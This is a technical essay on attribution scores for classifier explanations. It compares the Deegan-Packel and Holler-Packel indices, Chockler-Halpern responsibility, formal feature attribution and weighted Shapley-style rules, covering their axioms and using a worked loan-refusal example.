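The Deegan-Packel score comes from a model of how the winners of a vote divide the rewards. Deegan and Packel (1978) proposed it in *A new index of power for simple n-person games* as an alternative to the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices, which also count winning coalitions that have unnecessary members. Freixas and Pons set out its assumptions: only minimal winning coalitions form, each is equally likely, and the members of the coalition that forms split the prize equally. The title of a later chapter, *To the (Minimal Winning) Victors Go the (Equally Divided) Spoils* (Deegan and Packel, 1983), summarizes these assumptions.

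A player's power is then its expected share of the prize, which is its Deegan-Packel score divided by |M|. If the minimal winning coalitions are {1,2} and {1,3,4}, player 1 receives half or a third of the prize with equal probability, so its expected share is 5/12. Player 2 expects 1/4, and players 3 and 4 expect 1/6 each. The shares add up to 1 because the winners always divide the whole prize. Biradar and colleagues leave out the division by |M|, so their scores add up to the number of causes. Whether a rule includes this division determines which axioms it satisfies.

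Manfred Holler arrived at minimal winning coalitions while comparing theoretical measures of power with how often each of Finland's parties, which numbered up to ten, took part in government. Holler recalls that he and Deegan and Packel did not know of each other's work, but that William Riker's "size principle" was being discussed at the time. Riker had argued in 1962 that politicians form coalitions only as large as they need to win.

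*The Potential of the Holler-Packel Value and Index* (Haradau and Napel, 2007) summarises Holler's 1982 argument. If joining a coalition is burdensome, people will deliberately form only coalitions in which every member is needed to win. A larger coalition may still win, but it forms by luck. Holler agrees with Deegan and Packel up to this point, but he treats the prize as a public good, such as a policy that all the members wanted. One member's enjoyment of the policy takes nothing away from another's, so each member receives the full value of 1. Adding a member's values over all minimal winning coalitions gives that member's Holler-Packel count.

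Voting theorists usually divide each count by the sum of all the counts and call the result the Holler-Packel index, or public good index. Haradau and Napel trace an informal version to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, so the index may have the longest documented history of any power measure.

Neither story applies literally to a classifier, because features such as age and credit score do not choose partners, avoid the costs of joining a coalition or collect a prize. The formulas still make sense as summaries of a list of causes, but anyone who uses them to explain a model needs another reason for either dividing the credit for a cause among its members or leaving it undivided.

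### Degrees of responsibility

The responsibility index comes from the study of causation. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; first published in 2004) starts with an election with 11 voters. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition of 2001, everyone who voted for the winner is a cause of the victory, whether the result was 11–0 or 6–5. Yet each supporter seems less responsible for the 11–0 victory, which would have happened without that person's vote.

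Chockler and Halpern therefore define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. After a 6–5 vote, any supporter could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. After an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides first, so the degree is 1/6, and after a 1001–0 vote it is 1/501.

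One early use of responsibility was checking computer systems. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, consider a requirement that at least one of the states a system can enter next has some property. If two of these states have the property, each has responsibility 1/2, and if a hundred have it, each has 1/100. A degree of responsibility of 1 indicates a single point of failure, while a very low degree may mean that the system has more backups than it needs. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

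Responsibility in this sense assumes that all the facts are known. For people who act under uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

A feature and the k other changes together form a change set, so Biradar and colleagues replace k+1 with the size of the smallest minimal change set that contains the feature. For a monotone function of yes-or-no features, the result equals Chockler and Halpern's degree when every feature is on and the output is yes.

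In other cases the two can differ, because the 2001 definition can count a null feature as a cause, such as switch A in the lamp example. If switch B moves from −1 to 1, the lamp stays on because B now matches A, and moving A to 0 would then turn it off. The outcome depends on A after one other change, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but its responsibility index is 0.

Both versions ignore how many causes contain a feature. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, where the responsible coalitions are {1,3} and {2,3}. Each player has a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both coalitions and the others to only one. But the degree can be compared across models, because 1/2 always means that the player needs one partner.

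### Scores for the refused loan

The minimal change sets {Age, Purpose}, {Age, Credit}, {Bank, Credit} and {Age, Bank} give these scores:

| Rule | Age | Bank | Credit | Purpose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel count | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Deegan-Packel score | 3/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

Every cause has two members, so each feature's Deegan-Packel score is half its Holler-Packel count. The responsibility index is the same for every feature, because each can reverse the refusal together with one other feature and none can do it alone.

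The minimal sufficient sets, {Age, Bank}, {Age, Credit} and {Purpose, Bank, Credit}, differ in size, so the rules now disagree about more than scale:

| Rule | Age | Bank | Credit | Purpose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel count | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Deegan-Packel score | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 11/6 |

The Deegan-Packel score ranks Age above Bank and Credit because both causes containing Age are pairs, while Bank and Credit each appear in one pair and one set of three. Biradar and colleagues regard each rule as informative in its own way and do not recommend one over the others.

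The paper on change sets also divides the counts and the Deegan-Packel scores by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 8 in this example. This keeps the scores between 0 and 1 but makes them depend on irrelevant features. If the bank added the applicant's favourite colour to the form and the model ignored it, n would rise from 4 to 5 and every score would halve, although the causes would stay the same. The later paper on sufficient sets, by the same authors, omits this factor from its definitions.

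### Formal feature attribution

Computer scientists also reached two of these rules without starting from voting. An earlier group had used the Holler-Packel count as a rule of thumb called the "hit rate", as Biradar and colleagues point out. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define the formal feature attribution (FFA) of a feature as the proportion of minimal sufficient sets that contain it:

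FFA(i) = |Mᵢ| / |M|.

They like this definition partly because it is easy to explain to someone who is not an expert. It is the percentage of explanations that use the feature. They also consider an objection, which is that a feature found in many explanations of size 2 should arguably count for more than one found in the same number of explanations of size 10. Their weighted version (WFFA) takes size into account:

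WFFA(i) = (1/|M|) × the sum of 1/|S| over every S in Mᵢ.

If someone picks a minimal sufficient set at random, FFA(i) is the probability that it contains i. If they then pick one of its members at random, WFFA(i) is the probability that they pick i. The WFFA values therefore add up to 1, and the FFA values add up to the average size of a minimal sufficient set.

Yu and colleagues illustrate FFA with a model that sums the outputs of three decision trees to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person the model predicts "no", and the two minimal sufficient sets are {education, weekly hours} and {education, marital status}. Education has an FFA of 1, and the other two features have 1/2 each. The weighted values are 1/2 for education and 1/4 for each of the others. SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution tool, both gave a non-zero score to the person's family relationship,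 a null feature, and neither ranked education highest.

FFA and WFFA rank the features within one prediction exactly as the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices do, because dividing every score by |M| cannot change their order. WFFA is also exactly the expected share in Deegan and Packel's model. Biradar and colleagues write that FFA and WFFA correspond exactly to the two indices, but |M| varies from one prediction to another, so dividing by it can change comparisons between predictions or models. The axioms that Biradar and colleagues prove for the undivided scores do not carry over to the divided ones.

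### Axioms for counts and shares

An axiomatic argument for a scoring rule lists properties that a good rule should have and proves that only one rule has them all. For the Holler-Packel count and the Deegan-Packel score, Biradar and colleagues use three shared axioms:

- Symmetry: renaming the features does not change their scores.
- Null feature: a feature that belongs to no minimal cause scores 0.
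- Minimal monotonicity: if every minimal cause that contains i in one game is also a minimal cause in another game, then i scores at least as much in the other game.

If exactly the same causes contain i in two games, minimal monotonicity applies in both directions, so i must have the same score in both. A feature's score can therefore depend only on the causes that contain it.

All three rules satisfy these axioms. The responsibility index does so because gaining causes cannot make a feature's smallest cause larger. To separate the rules, Biradar and colleagues add a fourth axiom that fixes the total of the scores. The result is the Deegan-Packel score if that total is |M|, and the Holler-Packel count if it is the sum of the sizes of all the causes.

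The proof works by induction on the number of causes. Take any rule that satisfies the three axioms and has the required total.

1. Suppose there is only one cause, T. The null feature axiom gives 0 to everything outside T. Swapping two members of T leaves the game unchanged, so by symmetry all members have the same score. The total then fixes that score. It is 1 each if the total is |T|, and 1/|T| each if the total is 1.
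2. Suppose there are m causes, and the rule's scores are already known for every game with fewer. Consider a feature i that belongs to some of the causes but not all. The causes in Mᵢ define a smaller game of their own, in which i has exactly the same causes. By minimal monotonicity, i has the same score in both games, and the score in the smaller game is known.
3. Only features that belong to every cause remain. Swapping two of them leaves every cause unchanged, so by symmetry they have equal scores. Subtracting the known scores from the total gives the amount they share.

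In the loan example, the Holler-Packel count of Purpose comes from the game whose only cause is {Age, Purpose}. The total is 2, so Purpose gets 1. For Bank, the smaller game has the causes {Bank, Credit} and {Age, Bank}. Credit and Age each belong to one cause, so they get 1 each by the single-cause case. The total is 4, which leaves 2 for Bank. For Age, the smaller game has three causes and a total of 6. Age's partners get 1 each, which leaves 3 for Age.

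### What the total contributes

The same three steps show that at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, whatever formula is used for the total. So any rule that satisfies symmetry, the null feature axiom and minimal monotonicity is the only such rule with its particular total. For example, the responsibility index is the only one whose scores add up to the sum of the responsibility indices, and the square of the Holler-Packel count, which nobody has proposed, is the only one whose scores add up to the sum of the squared counts.

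Uniqueness is therefore weak evidence for a rule when the required total comes from the rule itself. In their paper on sufficient sets, Biradar and colleagues write the total for the Holler-Packel count as the sum of |Mᵢ| over all features, which is the sum of the counts. They had already conceded in their paper on change sets that the value "is not intuitively obvious".

A better defence is that each total has a meaning. A total of |M| means that each cause has one unit of credit for its members to share, as in Deegan and Packel's divided prize. If the total is instead the sum of the causes' sizes, each cause gives one unit to every member, as in Holler's public good. The theorem shows what follows from each assumption but gives no reason to prefer either.

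The choice is easier to see in Holler and Packel's 1983 axioms, which Haradau and Napel describe as symmetry, the null feature axiom and two further conditions. The first of these two is that scores add up when games with no minimal causes in common are merged. The second is that when a game has a single minimal cause, at least one member of that cause receives 1. By symmetry, every member then receives 1. Since any game is a merger of single-cause games, adding up the scores gives the Holler-Packel count. If the members of a single cause had to share the 1 instead, the same argument would give the Deegan-Packel score. Any other weight based on the cause's size would also give a rule of this kind.

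Haradau and Napel add a characterisation based on a potential, a single number for each game such that a player's score is the amount by which the number falls when that player leaves. For the Holler-Packel count, the potential is the number of minimal causes. The loan example has four change sets, so its potential is 4. If the applicant's age cannot change, only {Bank, Credit} is left, so Age scores 4 − 1 = 3. When a rule has a potential, removing either of two features changes the other's score by the same amount. For Age and Bank that amount is one, because {Age, Bank} is the only change set that contains both.

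They prove that the Holler-Packel count is the only rule that has a potential and whose scores add up to the sum of the causes' sizes. The condition on the total is not enough by itself, since they show that a rule giving the whole total to the lowest-numbered player also meets it. The Deegan-Packel score, which divides credit rather than counting causes, has a potential too. Its potential is the sum of 1/|S| over all minimal causes, so the choice between the two scores depends on the total.

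Biradar and colleagues also give two properties that distinguish the rules without referring to totals. Count monotonicity means that a feature in more causes never scores less. The Holler-Packel count satisfies this, but the Deegan-Packel score does not, since one cause of size 2 adds more to a feature's score than two causes of size 10. Individual set monotonicity means that a feature's score must rise when a cause is replaced with a proper subset that still contains the feature. The Deegan-Packel score satisfies this, but the Holler-Packel count does not, because it stays the same. These properties are more useful than the totals for choosing between the rules, because one can judge directly whether a reason that needs fewer conditions should count for more.

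### Why the scores cannot always sum to 1

People often want importance scores to add up to 1 so that they can read the scores as percentages. No rule can always give scores that add up to 1 and also satisfy symmetry, the null feature axiom and minimal monotonicity. Biradar and colleagues prove this with four features and two games.

Suppose the only minimal cause is {1,2}. Features 3 and 4 are null and score 0, so the scores of features 1 and 2 must add up to 1, and by symmetry each is 1/2. The same reasoning gives features 3 and 4 a score of 1/2 each when {3,4} is the only minimal cause. Now suppose the minimal causes are {1,2} and {3,4}. Feature 1 belongs to the same minimal cause as before, so minimal monotonicity requires it to keep its score of 1/2. The same is true of the other three features, so the scores total 2 instead of 1.

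Replacing 1 with another positive constant does not help, since the scores in the last game would still add up to twice the constant. Making the total depend only on the number of features does not help either, because all these games have four features. The total therefore has to vary with the list of causes.

WFFA scores always add up to 1 and satisfy symmetry and the null feature axiom, so WFFA must violate minimal monotonicity. In the proof's example, feature 1 has a WFFA of 1/2 when {1,2} is the only cause, and 1/4 when {3,4} is also a cause. FFA violates minimal monotonicity in the same example, falling from 1 to 1/2, even though its total is not constant.

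The version of the loan model with only the first two approval rules shows what this means in practice. Its minimal change sets are {Age, Purpose} and {Age, Credit}. Applying each formula to the change sets of the two models gives:

| Score | Age, four rules | Age, two rules | Purpose, four rules | Purpose, two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel count | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel score | 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
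| Responsibility index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| FFA formula | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| WFFA formula | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Purpose appears in only one cause in both models, {Age, Purpose}, but its WFFA doubles when the bank drops the other two rules. Age appears in one fewer cause in the new model, yet its WFFA also rises. An auditor who compared the WFFA values might conclude that the new model relies more on age, even though the applicant now has fewer ways to reverse the refusal by changing age. The Shapley-Shubik index, whose values also always add up to 1, rises for Age too. Biradar and colleagues take such results as a sign that scoring rules with minimal monotonicity are better for comparing models.

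A WFFA score is a share, so it should fall when other causes appear. WFFA is suitable for describing how the explanations of one prediction are distributed among its features. For comparisons across predictions or models, it is safer to use the undivided scores, or to report |M| next to the shares so that readers can recover the undivided scores.

### Axioms for responsibility

For the responsibility index, Biradar and colleagues keep symmetry and the null feature axiom, and replace the other two with:

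- Minimum size monotonicity: the smaller a feature's smallest cause, the higher its score, or at least no lower. Features whose smallest causes have equal sizes have equal scores, even in different games.
- Unit efficiency: a feature that is a minimal cause by itself scores 1.
- Contraction: if one merges several non-null features into a single feature, the merged feature scores no more than its parts did in total. If the merged features form a smallest cause for each of them, it scores exactly that total.

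In the loan example, merging Age and Purpose produces a feature that can reverse the refusal on its own. It scores 1, the sum of its parts' scores (1/2 + 1/2). Merging Purpose and Bank, which do not form a change set, produces a feature that can reverse the refusal only together with Age or Credit. It scores 1/2, less than its parts' total of 1.

To see why the index always satisfies contraction, suppose the merged feature's smallest cause comes from an original cause of size k, and that t of the k members are among the merged features. Those t members now count as one, so the cause has size k − t + 1 and the merged feature scores 1/(k − t + 1). Before the merger each of the t members scored at least 1/k, or t/k together. The axiom therefore holds if

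1/(k − t + 1) ≤ t/k.

This rearranges to (t − 1)(t − k) ≤ 0, which is true because t lies between 1 and k.

The uniqueness proof is shorter than for the other rules. By minimum size monotonicity, a feature's score depends only on the size k of its smallest cause, so it is enough to find the score in a game with one cause of size k. If k is 1, the score is 1 by unit efficiency. If k is larger, we can merge the whole cause into a single feature, which scores 1 by unit efficiency. By contraction, the members' scores before the merge add up to 1, and by symmetry they are equal, so each is 1/k.

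This theorem has a little more content than the ones about totals, because none of its axioms specifies the sum of the index. Still, most of the result follows from minimum size monotonicity, which already implies that a feature in a hundred causes of size 2 scores no higher than a feature in one. The remaining axioms determine only how fast the score falls with size. Contraction rules out 1/k², for example, because the members of a single cause of size 2 would score 1/4 each, and merging them would raise their total from 1/2 to 1.

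### Responsibility in the two games

The meaning of the responsibility index depends on the chosen game. For example, when all three features in the function "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" are true, each feature guarantees the output by itself, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1}, {2} and {3}. Reversing the output requires changing all three, so the only minimal change set is {1,2,3}.

| Score of each feature | From sufficient sets | From change sets |
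|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel count | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel score | 1 | 1/3 |
| Responsibility index | 1 | 1/3 |

Chockler and Halpern's value is 1/3, because two other features must change before the output depends on the remaining one. The two columns swap if "and" replaces "or". Biradar and colleagues cite Chockler's work for the responsibility index in both papers, but they apply the index to change sets in one and to sufficient sets in the other. Only the change-set version measures what Chockler and Halpern intended.

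After an 11–0 vote, fixing any six votes guarantees the victory, so each supporter's smallest sufficient set has six members and the index based on sufficient sets is 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, guaranteeing the victory requires all six supporters' votes, so the index is again 1/6. Chockler and Halpern wanted to distinguish these two cases, and the index based on change sets does so as they intended, giving 1/6 for the 11–0 vote and 1 for the 6–5 vote.

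It is easy to make small mistakes in such calculations. Chockler and colleagues consider a circuit that is on if X and Y are on, or X and Z, or Y and Z, or X and U. When all four inputs are on, X has a responsibility of 1/2 by their definition, because only one other input, Y, has to change before the outcome depends on X. With Y off, the circuit stays on because X and Z are on, but turning off X as well turns it off. They give X a responsibility of 1/3 because they say two other inputs must change first.

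If X stands for Age, U for Purpose, and Y and Z for Bank and Credit, this circuit's minimal sufficient sets are the minimal change sets of the loan example, and its minimal change sets are the loan example's minimal sufficient sets. The circuit's change sets give U a responsibility of 1/3 and the other inputs 1/2 each, while its sufficient sets give all four inputs 1/2.

The choice of game also affects how a feature's scores change when a decision gains a second way to reach the same output. Suppose an output first depends on "x₁ and x₂", and a developer extends the condition to "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", with every feature true. The sufficient sets that contain feature 1 stay the same, so its scores based on them do too. Its change sets go from {1} to {1,3} and {1,4}. Feature 1 is now less critical, because changing it alone no longer changes the output, and its responsibility index based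 on change sets falls from 1 to 1/2. However, its Deegan-Packel score based on the same sets stays at 1, and its Holler-Packel count rises from 1 to 2.

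## Choosing the weight of a minimal cause by its size

The Holler-Packel count and the Deegan-Packel score both go through the minimal causes that contain a feature and add something for each. The count adds 1 whatever the size of the cause, and the Deegan-Packel score adds 1/|S|. We can generalise both rules by choosing a weight w(k) for causes of size k and giving feature i the score

φᵢ = the sum of w(|S|) over every S in Mᵢ.

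Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, call such scores weighted sums of minimal supports and propose using them to explain answers to database queries. They let the weight depend on n, the total number of features, as well as on k. They also suggest scoring the inputs of a classifier this way, using minimal sufficient sets instead of minimal supports.

The responsibility index uses only the smallest cause, so it is not a weighted sum. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) gives an example with the minimal supports {1,2}, {2,3} and {4,5}. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, fact 4 has a responsibility of 1/2, because deleting fact 2 is enough to make the answer depend on fact 4. Fact 1 has a responsibility of only 1/3, because making the answer depend on it requires deleting fact 3 and either fact 4 or fact 5. Facts 1 and 4 each belong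 to a single pair, so every weighted sum of minimal supports gives them equal scores.

### Why the axioms leave the weight open

Symmetry, the null feature axiom, minimal monotonicity and a required total for the scores together determine a rule. Suppose the required total is the sum of g(|S|) over all minimal causes S, where g is any nonnegative function. In a game whose only minimal cause has k members, the features outside it score 0 and the members have equal scores, so each member gets g(k)/k. The induction used to prove the earlier uniqueness theorems then determines the scores in every other game.

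The resulting rule is the weighted sum with

w(k) = g(k)/k.

The scores under this rule add up to the required total, because each cause S contributes g(|S|)/|S| to the score of each of its |S| members. If no weight is negative, the rule also satisfies minimal monotonicity, because gaining a cause never lowers a feature's score.

Setting g(k) = 1 gives the Deegan-Packel score, and g(k) = k gives the Holler-Packel count. We can start from any non-negative weight w(k) and set g(k) = k × w(k), so every such weight has its own uniqueness theorem. For example, 1/√k is the only weight that gives each cause of size k a total credit of √k. The axioms make the members of a cause share its credit equally, but they do not determine how much credit a cause of each size gets.

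### Smaller causes and more causes

Bienvenu and colleagues narrow the choice with two demands:

- Size: all else equal, a feature that belongs to smaller minimal causes should score higher.
- Number: all else equal, a feature that belongs to more minimal causes should score higher.

They drew these demands from examples in which Chockler and Halpern's responsibility seems to give the wrong answer. If the minimal supports are {1} and {2,3}, all three facts have a responsibility of 1/2, although fact 1 is enough by itself and facts 2 and 3 are enough only together. If the minimal supports are {1,2}, {3,4} and {3,5}, facts 1 and 3 both have a responsibility of 1/2, although fact 3 belongs to twice as many supports.

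Bienvenu and colleagues prove that a weighted sum meets both demands if its weights are positive and strictly decrease with size. When the weight depends only on size, these conditions are also necessary. In a game with two disjoint causes of different sizes, the smaller cause must have the larger weight. If one feature belongs to two causes of size k and another to only one, with no other overlaps, the number demand requires 2w(k) > w(k), so w(k) must be positive.

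The Deegan-Packel score therefore passes, but the Holler-Packel count fails the size demand because its weight does not fall as causes get larger. The total credit g for a cause may grow with its size, but it must grow more slowly than the size.

### What "all else equal" means

One way to compare features α and β is to match each cause containing β with a cause containing α that is no larger, using each cause containing α at most once. If such a matching exists, α should score higher when one of its matched causes is strictly smaller or when it has a cause left over. Weighted sums always agree with this test if the weights are positive and strictly decrease with cause size.

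The Shapley-Shubik index does not. If features are added one at a time in a random order, a feature's index is the probability that adding it turns a losing set into a winning one. Bienvenu and colleagues consider the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices sensible measures too, so they looked for a meaning of "all else equal" under which these indices also meet both demands.

One difficulty is that causes can overlap. In one example, the minimal causes are {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {5,6,7} and {5,8,9,10}. The matching test ranks feature 1 above feature 5 because its causes are smaller, but the Shapley-Shubik index gives both features the same value, about 0.188. Both of feature 1's causes also include feature 2, whereas feature 5 has two separate groups of partners.

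Causes that contain neither of the two features being compared can also change their order. Suppose the only minimal causes are {1,2} and {5,6,7}. The Shapley-Shubik index is 3/10 for feature 1 and 2/15 for feature 5, in line with the size demand. Now add the causes {2,3} and {2,4}. The causes that contain feature 1 or feature 5 are the same as before, but the index falls to 31/420 for feature 1 and 38/420 for feature 5, which reverses their order. Features 3 and 4 can now take the place of feature 1, so it is critical less often.

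Bienvenu and colleagues deal with both problems by requiring what they call a domination witness. This is a matching of causes, as before, together with a one-to-one map η from the features other than α to the features other than β. The map must meet two conditions:

- For each matched pair of causes, η sends α's partners to partners of β.
- If a set without α already wins, η sends it to a set that also wins.

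The same map η has to work for every pair of causes, which rules out the overlapping example. Feature 2 is a partner of feature 1 in both of feature 1's causes, but no feature is a partner of feature 5 in both of feature 5's causes, so η cannot map feature 2 to any feature. In the interference example, η must map feature 2 to 6 or 7. The winning set {2,3} then becomes a pair that contains 6 or 7 but not 5, and every such pair loses. Neither comparison counts as "all else equal", so the demands do not apply.

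When a witness exists, α scores at least as high as β under the Shapley-Shubik index. To see why, suppose β turns η(X) from a losing set into a winning one. Then η(X) contains all of β's partners in some cause, so X contains all of α's partners in the matched cause. X must lose, because otherwise η(X) would already win. Adding α therefore turns X into a winning set. Since X and η(X) have the same size, they count equally in the Shapley-Shubik index, the Banzhaf index and any other score that weights sets by size. If α has a smaller matched cause or an extra cause, α is critical in at least one further set, so its score is strictly higher.

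Weighted sums ignore overlap and interference. In the interference example, the 1/size rule gives feature 1 a score of 1/2 and feature 5 a score of 1/3, with or without the added causes. Bienvenu and colleagues see no conceptual reason to think either approach explains outcomes better, but they find weighted sums easier to understand and compute.

### The 1/size rule is a Shapley value

The Shapley value generalises the Shapley-Shubik index to games in which a set can be worth any number. It is the average amount by which a feature raises the worth when it joins, over all orders in which the features can arrive. Consider the game in which the worth of a set is the number of minimal causes inside it:

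u(S) = the number of minimal causes M contained in S.

When a feature joins, the worth rises by one for each cause it completes. If features join in a random order, each member of a cause M is equally likely to join last, so it completes M with probability 1/|M|. The expected rise when feature i joins is therefore the sum of 1/|M| over the causes that contain i, which is its Deegan-Packel score.

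In the loan example, the minimal sufficient sets are {Age, Bank}, {Age, Credit} and {Purpose, Bank, Credit}. If the features arrive in the order Purpose, Credit, Age, Bank, then Age completes one set and raises the worth by 1, and Bank completes the other two and raises it by 2. In the ordinary yes-or-no game, only Age would raise the worth in this order, because Purpose, Credit and Age already win before Bank arrives.

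Bienvenu and colleagues prove the same result from four axioms that characterise the Shapley value. Symmetry gives interchangeable features equal values, and the null axiom gives 0 to features that never change a set's worth. Efficiency makes the values add up to the worth of the full set, and linearity makes a feature's value in a sum of two games equal the sum of its values in each. The counting game is the sum of one game for each cause M, in which a set is worth 1 if it contains M and 0 otherwise. The first three axioms give each member of M a value of 1/|M| in that game. By linearity, a feature's value in the counting game is then the sum of 1/|M| over the causes M that contain it.

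Changing only the worth of each cause gives other weights. If a complete cause of size k is worth k × w(k), each member receives w(k). This worth is the g(k) of the earlier derivation. The Holler-Packel count uses w(k) = 1, so it is the Shapley value of the game in which a set is worth the sum of the sizes of the causes inside it.

The same scores are also Banzhaf values of other games. The unnormalised Banzhaf value adds up a feature's contributions to all sets that lack it. Each member of a cause of size k completes that cause in 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of these sets, so if the cause is worth w(k)/2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, each member again receives w(k).

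### What Shapley's axioms settle

The theorem that only one rule satisfies the Shapley axioms is often used to justify Shapley values for attribution, but it applies only after someone has decided what each set of features is worth. For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers usually give winning sets a worth of 1 and losing sets 0, which leads to the Shapley-Shubik index. If a set's worth is instead the number of minimal causes it contains, the result is the Deegan-Packel score. A suitable choice of worth can produce any weighted sum over minimal causes, so the theorem is not a reason to choose one of these scores over another.

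Bienvenu and colleagues also ask what the axioms mean when worth can only be 0 or 1. They accept symmetry and the null axiom, and would add that every relevant fact must score above 0. Efficiency is more doubtful, because it fixes the total at 1 for every query and database, so adding a relevant fact affects the scores of all the others. Linearity makes no sense for these games, because adding two of them gives the full set a worth of 2.

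Game theorists can replace linearity with the transfer axiom, which Pradeep Dubey introduced in 1975. It requires a feature's scores in the games "v or v′" and "v and v′" to add up to the same total as its scores in v and v′. Among rules for simple games, only the Shapley-Shubik index satisfies both transfer and the other axioms. Bienvenu and colleagues do not find transfer obviously desirable, and add that all weighted sums satisfy it anyway.

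A weighted sum that meets the number demand cannot satisfy transfer. Let v be the game with the single cause {1} and v′ the game with the single cause {2}. Feature 1 scores w(1) in v and 0 in v′. It scores w(1) in "v or v′", where the causes are {1} and {2}, and w(2) in "v and v′", where the only cause is {1,2}. Transfer requires the last two scores to have the same sum as the first two, so w(2) would have to be 0, but the number demand requires it to be positive. Anyone who wants to show that the Shapley-Shubik index is the only acceptable score for yes-or-no outcomes has to defend both transfer and the requirement that scores total 1.

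Being a Shapley value does not make a score sensible either. Bienvenu and colleagues consider a game in which the value of a set of facts is the number of its members that belong to some minimal support contained in the set. When the minimal supports are {1} and {2,3}, each fact gets a Shapley value of 1, which violates the size demand.

Another game counts the ways to match a query, and its Shapley value can even be highest for a null fact. Suppose a match is any three links in a row, with repeats allowed. The database has several points aᵢ, each with a link to itself and a link to b, and one link from b to c. Each loop satisfies the query alone, so all the other links are null. But for each aᵢ, one match goes round the loop, on to b and then to c. With k loops, the link from b to c belongs to k matches of three facts each, so it scores k/3. Each loop scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6, so with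 six loops the link from b to c has the highest score in the database, 2, although it is null.

### Blame for contradictions

Logicians had already used the 1/size rule to decide which statements are most to blame for a contradiction. Adding a statement to an inconsistent collection never makes it consistent, so inconsistency is monotone, and its minimal causes are the minimal inconsistent sets. In *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets*, Hunter and Konieczny (2008) define one score that counts the minimal inconsistent sets containing a statement and another that adds up 1/size over those sets. They prove that the 1/size score is the Shapley value of the counting game. *Decomposing Inconsistencies* describes a more general method, which starts from a measure of a whole collection's inconsistency and takes each statement's Shapley or Banzhaf value.

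In one of Hunter and Konieczny's examples, the statement "b and not b" contradicts itself, while "not a" belongs to two minimal inconsistent sets, one of two statements and one of three. Counting the sets ranks "not a" higher, by 2 to 1, but weighting each set by 1/size ranks "b and not b" higher, by 1 to 5/6 (1/2 + 1/3).

One argument for taking size into account uses a lottery. One statement is that some ticket will win, and for each of n tickets there is another that this ticket will not win. Together the n + 1 statements form a single minimal inconsistent set. With two or three tickets the contradiction is glaring, but with a million it seems slight. Each statement belongs to one such set for any n, so its count is always 1, while its 1/size score is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows.

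In *On the Measure of Conflicts*, Hunter and Konieczny (2010) replace the Shapley axiom of linearity because it involves adding two measures of inconsistency, which they compare to adding a temperature in Fahrenheit to the same temperature in Celsius. Their replacement is a condition on joining collections of statements, which requires scores to add up when the join creates no new conflicts.

The 2008 version of this condition is too restrictive because it covers joining only two collections at a time. Suppose three statements put the same meeting on different days, Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, so any two conflict. Joining the Monday–Tuesday pair to the Monday–Wednesday pair adds the conflict between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the condition does not apply. The 2010 version covers joining all three pairs at once, because the full collection has exactly three conflicts, one from each pair.

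The other axioms are symmetry, a score of 0 for statements in no conflict, scores that sum to the collection's inconsistency, and an inconsistency of 1 for every minimal inconsistent set. The proof shows, before using the last axiom, that each member of a minimal inconsistent set M scores I(M)/|M|, where I(M) is the inconsistency of M. If I(M) depends only on the size k of M, this score is again g(k)/k.

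The lottery example is a reason to doubt that last axiom. The axiom fixes the total inconsistency at 1 for a lottery of any size, but the example was supposed to show that a large lottery contains hardly any conflict. Setting I(M) = 1/|M| would make the total also fall as the lottery grows, and would give a weight of 1/k².

### One small cause against several larger ones

The size and number demands do not determine how many larger causes should outweigh a smaller one. A game with five features and the minimal causes {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {5} allows a comparison of one singleton with three pairs. The singleton is {5} rather than {1} because {1} and {1,2} cannot both be minimal causes in the same game.

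| Weight of a cause of size k | Feature 1, in three pairs | Feature 5, alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/k | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1/k² | 3/4 | 1 |
| 2⁻ᵏⁿ | 3/1024 | 1/32 |
| 1 + 2⁻ᵏⁿ | 3 + 3/1024 | 1 + 1/32 |

Under the 1/size rule, two pairs equal a singleton and three outweigh it. Under 1/k², it takes five pairs to outweigh a singleton. The ratio w(1)/w(2) is the number of pairs that a singleton is worth, and someone has to choose it. The Shapley-Shubik index gives feature 5 the higher score, 11/20 to 3/10. Under that index, no feature can score higher than one that produces the outcome alone.

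Bienvenu and colleagues designed the weight 2⁻ᵏⁿ so that no number of larger causes can outweigh a smaller one. A feature whose smallest cause has size k has a score of at least 2⁻ᵏⁿ. A feature whose causes all have more than k members has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them, each with a weight of at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ⁿ, so its score is at most half of 2⁻ᵏⁿ.

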